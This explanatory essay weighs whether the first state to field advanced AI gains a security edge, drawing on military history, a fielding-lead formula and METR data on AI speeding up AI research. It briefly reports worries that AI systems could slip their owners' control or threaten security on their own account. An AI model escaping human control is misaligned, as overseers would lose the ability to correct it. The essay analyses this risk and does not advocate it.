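# Does the first state to field advanced AI gain a security advantage, and do democratic constraints offset it?

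## The two claims and what each assumes

Many governments and AI companies hold that the first state to put the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) into regular use in its armed forces and intelligence services will gain a large security advantage over its rivals. This is the first-mover claim. It usually comes with the drag claim, which is that law, courts and public opinion slow democracies down, so an authoritarian rival, in practice China, could catch up with them or pass them.

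Both claims recurred in American politics in autumn 2026. On 21 September, President Donald Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised to keep the United States ahead of China, as Raw Story reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). About two weeks earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had gone further, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

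Critics asked what the winner of an AI race would gain. In the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a lead matters for security only if it changes what one side can do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard does not. His example of a lead that matters is a Chinese system for cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. He would ask whether any supposed lead works outside a benchmark (a standardised test), beats the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release. He still accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues.

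### Frontier models and the firms that build them

The AI in dispute is a "model", a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings called parameters or weights. Developers set them by training the program on huge amounts of text, code and images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Firms sell these models mostly to offices and programmers, but armed forces are also interested because the same model that drafts a contract or writes software can look for security flaws.

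AI developers need compute, or processing power, to train models, to run them each time someone uses them, and to experiment with better training methods. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, so a chip shortage slows research as well as products. American firms have far more compute than Chinese firms, partly because the US government restricts exports of the best chips to China and partly because American firms have more money. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

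The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are a few months behind, according to estimates that Tuquero collected in January for *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (2026). The Chinese firms have often released open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter because the parameters are public. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, a former American cyber diplomat, said that using a closed model is like eating at a restaurant, while an open one comes with the recipe.

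AI is also a general-purpose technology, one that many industries adopt and that changes how they work. China's top economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as Transformer reported in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People arguing about which state will field advanced AI first tend to use the atomic bomb as their model. The American government commissioned, paid for and owned the first atomic bombs, and nobody else could buy one. By contrast, private firms build frontier AI models, answer to investors and sell to customers around the world.

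Because companies build advanced AI, the state is a customer, and its supplier can argue about terms. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes both public tension between Anthropic and the Pentagon and extensive cooperation behind it. The companies also hold the expertise. In an essay that Axios summarised in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named AI companies themselves as a risk because they control the data centres, train the models and know best how to use them. And because American models are sold to the public, Chinese developers can query them in bulk and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation that has no equivalent for bombs.

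### The first-mover claim, premise by premise

The claim needs all of the following to be true, at least to some degree.

1. More capable AI gives a state more military power.
2. The state whose firms build a capability first has it while its rivals do not.
3. That gap lasts long enough for the state to use it.
4. The state can turn a better model into something its forces actually use. A model lead has to become a fielded lead.
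5. Rivals cannot cancel the result, whether by copying it, building defences, drawing on other strengths such as factories or nuclear weapons, or acting before the gap opens.

The size of the claimed advantage determines how much the argument relies on each premise. A modest version holds that a state with the better model will, for some months, be better at tasks such as breaking into networks. The strongest version claims a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Bessent's "nothing else would matter" makes sense only on something close to the strongest version. That version depends mostly on the premise about cancellation, because a rival with nuclear missiles and the world's largest manufacturing base has considerable means of cancelling the advantage.

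Bauschard raises two further difficulties. The first is an unstated premise that the AI will keep obeying the state that owns it. Amodei warns of both losing control of AI systems and Chinese military dominance in the same essay, and Bauschard finds the two warnings hard to reconcile. The second is that a rival might act before the gap opens. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American firms were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. On that view, a large lead could cause the conflict it was supposed to deter.

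Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is among the fullest statements of the first-mover claim and gives reasons for nearly every premise. On military power, the company points to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. On fielding, the company writes that a regime can field a new capability "in weeks, not years". On duration, it argues that leads compound because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and because AI does a growing share of the research on its own successors.

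The paper then sets out two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic expects this lead to deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. In the second, Washington has done little. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad.

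In that second scenario, Anthropic writes that democracies have no security advantage over China in AI, although they developed the technology first. So by the company's own account, inventing first is not enough, and a country with a short lead can lose to one that adopts AI faster. The paper also treats adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience as fronts of the competition, though it ranks the intelligence of the models highest. It rejects the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. The claim that fielding takes weeks has the least support. Anthropic cites Chinese military purchases of DeepSeek models, which show that fielding happens, but gives no case in which it took weeks. Anthropic also asserts, rather than shows, that a lead of a year or two would bring successful deterrence.

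### The drag claim, premise by premise

Trump put this claim most plainly in an earlier post, quoted in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. He wrote that the United States was beating all countries, but "that won't last long" if 50 states had a hand in the rules and approvals. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reports that he also made the comparison the argument needs, saying that China could gain through faster moves and lighter barriers.

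1. Law and public opinion slow democracies in building AI or in fielding it.
2. They do not slow authoritarian rivals as much, and nothing else does either.
3. The difference is large enough to matter, given the size of the lead.
4. The slower state is the less secure one.

A little arithmetic shows why the comparison matters so much. Let L be the model lead in months. Let A be the time the leading state needs to field a capability once it has the model, and B the time its rival needs. The leader's forces have the capability after A months and the rival's after L + B, so

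fielded lead = L + B − A.

In a hypothetical case, one state's models are six months ahead of its rival's. If both sides take 18 months to field a model, the leader fields six months earlier, because the equal delays cancel out. If the leader takes 24 months and the rival 18, they field at the same time. If the leader takes 30, the rival fields six months earlier, despite having the worse model throughout. Showing that American procurement or courts are slow is therefore not enough to show that the United States would lose its lead, which also requires measuring Chinese delays.

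The drag may also be too small to offset the advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete proposals for AI safety rules would reduce it by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, to about 9.8 times. That estimate doesn't include local opposition to data centres, which state lawmakers were turning into restrictions at a record pace in 2026. Such opposition directly affects the supply of compute and could reduce the advantage far more.

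### What "offset" can mean

People who say that democratic constraints "offset" a lead may have any of three outcomes in mind.

- Constraints shrink a democracy's own lead. It stays ahead, by less. To show this, one has to count the months that a given rule costs.
- Constraints let a rival overtake. The fielded lead has to turn negative, which takes evidence about both countries. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, made this claim when they said it would "let China take the lead on AI".
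- Constraints improve what a state fields, and so add to its security. A system that works may be worth more than an earlier one that fails or that an enemy can hijack.

ChinaTechNews's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an unnamed analysis that defends a version of the last. According to the analysis, regulation would reduce the risk of cyberattacks and weapons misuse, and would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely on American models for their own progress.

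Politicians easily confuse these outcomes. A law that delays a country by two months cuts a six-month lead to four months but doesn't reverse it. The formula above also leaves out quality, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a constraint could shorten the lead while making the country safer.

### Who holds which view, and what they stand to gain

Trump and Bessent hold strong forms of both claims, but their administration has not agreed on what winning means. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a definition based on market share. Edelman thinks that US officials use the race more as a justification for policies they want anyway, while in China it is more deeply built into politics and the economy.

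AI companies have money at stake. The Wire China notes that they invoke the race to ask for energy projects, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic asks Washington to restrict chips to China, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, all of which would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point about Chinese open models. Commercial interest does not settle who is right, and companies' interests also differ. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei even asks his industry to slow down, without giving up the American lead.

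Chinese officials reject the framing, and they have an interest in doing so because it justifies the controls on their chips. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman on American "fear-mongering" and a Fudan University scholar on the dangers of winner-takes-all thinking. Yet Beijing also ties model capability to national security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities.

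Academic and think-tank sceptics mostly argue that Washington has misread China. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI used throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at any mental task. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a contest over platforms and adoption in which several countries can win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the Transformer article, calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". (Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the think tanks in its story.) This is good evidence about Chinese intentions, but it is weaker evidence against the first-mover claim than the sceptics suggest, because being first could bring a security advantage even if the other side never entered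 a race.

The democracies also differ from one another. The United States leads in AI and has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but a growing number of state laws. The European Union has a single AI Act and no developer on par with the leading American ones. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, but the parent company is American, and British governments have relied mainly on existing regulators. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry about depending on American firms and about what would happen if Washington cut them off. For these Europeans, the first mover is an ally, and the drag claim is about how far behind that ally they can safely be.

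## First to invent, first to field, first to use well

A state can be the first to invent a military technology, the first to field it, or the first to work out how to fight with it. People who make the first-mover claim tend to assume that one country will do all three. Sometimes one does, but often the three are split among different countries.

| Technology | First to invent | First to field | First to use well |
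|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding shells | France | Britain and others | Britain and others |
| Railways, rifles and the telegraph, combined | Several countries | Several countries | Prussia |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain | Britain | Britain, with Germany level within a few years |
| Tank | Britain | Britain | Germany |
| Aircraft carrier | Britain | Britain | United States and Japan |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | United States | United States |

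*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses two cases at opposite extremes. The French invented exploding shells, but the British and others adopted them faster and used them better. American stealth aircraft and satellite-guided weapons gave the United States an edge that other countries took decades to match. CNAS counts this among the most lasting first-mover advantages in modern military history.

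### Three weapons that Britain had first

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with turbine engines and a main armament consisting only of big guns. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, so it made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) concluded that newer naval powers such as Germany gained on Britain as a result, after an initial period of inferiority. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, this was because they had no old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

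Germany needed only three to five years to match the new ship, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). German yards had little more than ten years' experience of building warships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, opposed more capable ships because of their cost and obstructed research on turbines. Yet by 1910–11 German firms were making modern turbines, some of them better than the British ones, and Krupp's six-inch armour protected a ship about as well as eight-inch British plate. Gilli and Gilli report that 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

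Britain may still have been right to go first. The German navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun ship since 1903, so Britain probably could not have protected its old fleet for long by doing nothing. Britain also kept the larger fleet throughout the war, but by then its advantage came from the shipyards and budget that let it build more ships, not from having had the design first.

Britain was first with the tank too, and sent it into battle in 1916. By the Battle of France in 1940, the British, French and German armies all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could support troops on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) credits the German victory to blitzkrieg, a way of fighting that combined all of these to overwhelm an enemy with much the same equipment. The example, often used as a warning to inventors,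 shows that a head start did not protect Britain 24 years later. It provides little evidence of what Britain could have done with its tanks in the first year or two, which is the period that matters if AI leads last only months.

The aircraft carrier is a better test, because its inventor misjudged it from the beginning. The Royal Navy created the carrier in 1918 with HMS Furious. It was the world's best navy at fighting with battleships, so it saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes that would help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and expected to fight across the Pacific. They saw that a carrier's planes could attack the enemy without battleships.

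Carrier warfare was still very hard to copy after the first two countries had shown how to do it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on it for 20 years and was only starting to become competent. So the carrier gave a long advantage to the two countries that first used it well, though neither had invented it.

### Money and the capacity to change

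Horowitz explains such cases with adoption-capacity theory. He argues that how an innovation spreads and who benefits from it depend on two requirements for adopting it. The first is financial intensity, the cost of adopting the innovation. This depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial, in which case civilian customers have already paid for much of its development. The second is organisational capital, a force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. An innovation requires a lot of organisational capital when it changes a service's view of its main job, or when it lowers the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

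Different combinations of financial cost and reorganisation favour different states. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing costs little but disrupts a group's habits. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, older, successful organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Carrier warfare requires both money and reorganisation. Most countries have decided against it and instead allied with the United States or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers.

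The theory therefore gives the leading power a reason to worry. Its wealth helps it meet the financial demand, but its past success makes the organisational demand harder to meet, because powerful people in the force owe their position to the old way of fighting. Horowitz's American examples from 2018 fit this. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to sort drone video, went ahead fairly easily because it did not change anyone's job or rank. But the US Navy passed over an armed aircraft based on the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier, and spent the money on a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets. The Royal Navy had similarly decided to use carriers to support battleships.

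The weak point is that an organisation's ability to adopt a technology is hard to measure in advance. Someone who knows that the Royal Navy failed with carriers can easily find organisational reasons afterwards. Horowitz concedes that explanations based on military culture risk being circular in this way, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. He does offer some signs to check beforehand: forces that spend a lot on research and development, are young, and define their task broadly should adapt better. These signs help to compare two armed forces, but they do not give a delay in months.

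### Whether military AI would spread fast

Horowitz's 2018 article applies the theory to AI. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because armed forces can build it into almost everything they own. He also sets out two scenarios.

If militaries mostly use AI that resembles civilian AI, companies around the world will have a commercial reason to develop or copy it, researchers will publish their methods, and governments will be able to buy from firms at home. The precedent is the railway. Every country in mid-19th-century Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Merchants wanted to ship goods, so dense railway networks went up everywhere, and no country could keep an advantage in the railways themselves. If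 AI follows this path, being first brings little advantage. The major powers end up with systems of similar quality and compete by having more of them or using them more cleverly.

In the other scenario, first movers gain more. Horowitz gives several conditions that would produce it:

- Training the best systems needs so much computing power that only the richest companies and countries can pay for it.
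- The most valuable military uses have no civilian counterpart. His example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed.
- Even familiar uses, such as recognising objects in images, need special protection against hacking, jamming and deception before a force can rely on them in war.
- The AI has to work with classified weapons and networks that outsiders cannot study.

Under these conditions the contest narrows to a few great powers, and a leading military that fails to reorganise has more to lose.

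Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go. A frontier model in 2026 can do many kinds of work, which strengthens the comparison with electricity and the case for expecting rapid spread. But the spending plans of the large American firms show that the condition about computing power has also been met. The two scenarios now apply to different stages of the same technology. Very few companies can train a frontier model, but running one takes far less hardware, as CNAS pointed out in 2018, so many more users can have it once someone sells or publishes it.

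China, a few months behind, is the fast follower that the railway scenario predicts. Horowitz also thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers, but this has not happened at the frontier. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, still describes the United States and China as dominating AI development, though it expects that high defence spending and a boom in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, may give smaller powers a chance to catch up. An American lead in models might therefore be short over China and long over almost everyone else, and only the lead over China matters much for the first-mover claim.

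### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli use Dreadnought for a different purpose from Horowitz, to explain why imitation worked for Germany in 1906 and has worked much less well for China. They argue that weapons have become too complex for a country that starts behind to save money and time by copying the leader. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that it can, and the Gillis agree that this was true a century ago.

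Their argument has two steps. The first is that a copier must already have specialised facilities for developing and making weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each additional part can interfere with others. In the First World War, a carmaker such as Rolls-Royce could produce a good aircraft engine within a year. Today the laboratories, test ranges and machine tools for military aircraft are so specialised that a strong civilian industry helps little. Japan led the world in much of high technology in the 1980s and 1990s and had worked with American arms makers for decades, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

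The second step is about tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing something and cannot fully write down. Thousands of engineers each hold a small piece of it, so a spy cannot get it by stealing drawings. Even the organization that developed it can lose it. When the US Navy wanted to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce a material called Fogbank, because few records existed and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

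China's J-20 stealth fighter is the main modern case. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. The American F-22 entered service in 2005. The J-20 followed in 2017, with older and weaker engines than its designers had intended. One of the intended engines had exploded in a ground test in 2015. Gilli and Gilli, whose evidence ends in early 2019, judged the J-20 still inferior at that point. They predicted that catching up would be slow and expensive, but not that China would fail.

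The complexity argument probably does not apply to all military technology. It explains stealth fighters well, but it was a poor guide to drones, which civilian industry could supply. In an interview with Gady (2019) for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away, because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed infrastructure that most countries lacked. Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were fighting each other with enormous numbers of cheap drones, many assembled from commercial parts.

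#### Does the argument hold for software?

Gilli and Gilli think that software makes advanced weapons harder to copy. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Software also causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. Engineers can see how an engine works by taking it apart, but they can't learn as much about a program by looking at the machine it runs on. The scholars they criticise, such as Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, had argued that countries can copy software quickly because it needs no large industry.

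Both positions are partly right about AI, because a model differs from the code in a fighter. A given model is much easier to copy than a given aircraft. Someone who steals a blueprint still has to build the aircraft, which is the hard part, whereas a stolen file of model weights is the finished product. Anyone with suitable chips can run it, without the specialised tools and years of flight tests that an aircraft requires. Open-weight models don't even have to be stolen.

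Building the next model is harder and probably depends a good deal on tacit knowledge. Developers learn from large numbers of experiments, many of which fail, and some of what they learn is likely to stay with the team. A state that relies on copying has to copy again every time the leader improves.

The difficulty also returns when a force puts a model inside a weapon. The model has to work with sensors, radios and control systems while an enemy tries to jam or deceive it, and Gilli and Gilli expect states to need heavy investment and much trial and error to achieve this. Their theory therefore supports the idea that leads in complete military systems built around AI will last, but it gives much less support to the idea that a lead in models will last because models are complex.

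### Adoption across a whole economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he focuses more on why some states were better at adopting new technologies on a large scale than on which state introduced them. Ding argues that power shifts when a general-purpose technology spreads through many industries, because only this raises productivity across the economy. The usual theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry.

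Ding's evidence is mostly historical. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews with a reply from Ding. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had a large class of mechanical engineers who could put machines into many kinds of workshops. In the second, Germany had the more celebrated chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its manufacturing. In the third, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely and more quickly.

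The mechanism is what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce many ordinary engineers able to apply a technology. An elite group of inventors is not enough. In 2024 he judged that the United States was better placed than China in AI on this measure, because it had more software engineering skill and its businesses had adopted more computing. His judgment complicates the common view that the United States is better at invention and China at adoption. Chinese policymakers may well want AI throughout the economy, as Chan told Congress, but they also need enough engineers to apply it.

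Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that one can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its effects take decades to arrive. The delay is the bigger problem for applying the theory to security, because Ding explains how economic power changes over a generation, and a state could gain or lose a great deal in a crisis long before that. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If so, a country short of engineers would be at less of a disadvantage.

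Japan is Ding's clearest case of a country that led in new industries but failed to take over economic leadership. David Kang explains that failure differently. He argues that Japan's population was too small for it to match the United States, whereas China has four times as many people as the United States and could equal its economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the American total in the early 1990s. China's is now at about 65 per cent, and China trails the United States in efficiency by more than Japan did. These figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but they don't rule out Kang's explanation.

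Even with these doubts, Horowitz and Ding give good reason to distrust measures that count only what a country can build. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose to measure a country's AI power by its total computing power and its number of frontier models. They compare this to counting fighter aircraft by generation, but a similar count of aircraft carriers in 1918 would have put Britain first.

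### The fielded lead in numbers

The distinction between having a model and fielding it can go into the formula from the previous section, written here in words:

fielded lead = model lead + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

The table applies it to a state whose models are seven months ahead, and then to two other model leads. All the delays are invented, and a negative result means the rival fields first. With a seven-month model lead and a rival that takes 18 months to field its models, both sides field their models at the same time if the leader takes 25 months.

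| Model lead (months) | Own delay (invented) | Rival's delay (invented) | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 18 | 1 |
| 7 | 30 | 18 | −5 |
| 0, because the rival copies the model at once | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| 24 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The top row also shows how old each army's technology is on a given day. The leader's forces have a model 24 months behind the newest one. The rival's forces have a model 18 months behind the rival's own newest, which puts it 25 months behind the newest overall. The leader's advantage is one month, and both armies are using technology about two years old.

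A month saved in fielding is worth as much as a month gained in research. It may also be easier to keep, since a rival can copy a model but can't steal a quick procurement system. In the bottom row, however, a slow bureaucracy would still leave a year of the 24-month lead, which is the upper end of what Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

The formula is too simple because it treats each delay as fixed. Fielding a first AI system may require new networks, security approvals and training, while replacing it with a better model could take much less time. A state that had done this preparatory work would then field every later model sooner. If this is right, the early adopter gains an advantage that outlasts any particular model, and how soon it can use a breakthrough depends on work done before the breakthrough as well as after it.

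The result also doesn't account for how well either side uses what it has. The Royal Navy fielded carriers before the American and Japanese navies did, but it planned to use them to help battleships aim.

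## Whether a lead can be decisive

A lead of several months in fielding advanced AI could matter very little or be almost decisive, depending on what a state can do in that time. People who debate AI and security use "advantage" to mean at least three different sizes of lead.

| Advantage | What the leader can do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Do certain military or intelligence tasks better until the rival catches up | Comparisons of both sides' systems on those tasks |
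| Compounding | Use its AI to improve its AI faster than the rival does, so that the gap widens | A gap that grows over time |
| Decisive | Impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers | A workable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block their use |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which requires a lead big enough for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an advantage just below that, "subnuclear dominance". A state with this advantage could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still respond with nuclear missiles. The paper uses the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that would also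 remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

People often use evidence of a small advantage to support a claim about a large one. Anthropic's paper on 2028, for instance, uses a model's ability to find software flaws, a marginal advantage in one kind of work, to support the claim that a lead would deter aggression in general. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss smaller advantages because no lead is decisive. If AI never cancels nuclear deterrence, then no lead in AI is decisive, but a state could still lose a war over an island because its rival had better AI.

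### From faster research to a disarmed rival

The best-known case that a lead can be decisive is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. The argument has four steps.

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer has to wait for human researchers.
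2. The leader reaches this point first, and its lead of a few months turns into a large gap in ability.
3. The leader's AI invents weapons or cyber tools that the rival cannot match.
4. These destroy or disable the rival's nuclear forces, or protect the leader from them.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the research step by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Aschenbrenner thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" because the leader's systems might go from roughly human level to far above it in that time.

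The weapons these writers have in mind include sensors that would make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, systems that could locate every mobile missile launcher, and huge swarms of drones. Aschenbrenner also imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of the technology. He doesn't want the United States to attack anyone.

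RAND, an American research organisation, has treated the possibility more cautiously. In February 2025 its researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five hard problems that AGI poses for national security:

- "wonder weapons" that suddenly give the first state to have them a significant advantage
- a broader shift in the balance of power
- non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that threaten security on their own account
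- greater instability between states.

Only the wonder weapons and the shift in power could favour the leading country. Bioweapons made by amateurs and uncontrolled AI would threaten the country that built the AI along with everyone else. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. He said such a model could seriously disrupt the balance between cyber attack and defence.

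#### The evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The research step has the best evidence of the four. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research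 that produces its successors, less than a year away.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure whether progress would then keep accelerating, because that requires a loop in which better AI does more research, the extra research produces more progress, and that progress produces better AI. Some economists have argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra researchers. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of that argument,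 but the shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

None of this shows that the gap between countries is widening. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, and a rival can use AI in its research too.

### What a lead of seven months means

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. From 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), it doubled about every seven months. If two developers are on the same path and one is behind, the ratio between their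 horizons is

ratio = 2^(model lead ÷ doubling time),

with both times in months.

| Model lead (months) | Ratio if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months | Rival's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours, at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | about 12 hours |
| 7 | 3.8 | 2 | about 7 hours |
| 14 | 15 | 4 | just under 2 hours |

When everyone speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in ability. With a seven-month lead, the leader's models used to handle tasks twice as long as its rival's models could, and now they handle tasks almost four times as long. If the gap in ability had stayed the same while both sides doubled their pace, the lead would have shrunk to about three and a half months.

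The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month figure would put the ratio for a seven-month lead between 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. But an error that affects every model equally does not change the ratio between two models' horizons.

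The ratio is still a poor measure of military power, because the leader's advantage depends on whether the tasks its forces need fall between the rival's seven-hour horizon and its own 27-hour one. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of military network takes a skilled person 20 hours. The leader's model can often do it and the rival's usually can't, so for seven months the leader has something close to a monopoly. With the same ratio of 3.8, the leader would have no advantage if the job took five hours, because both models could do it, or a thousand hours, because neither could.

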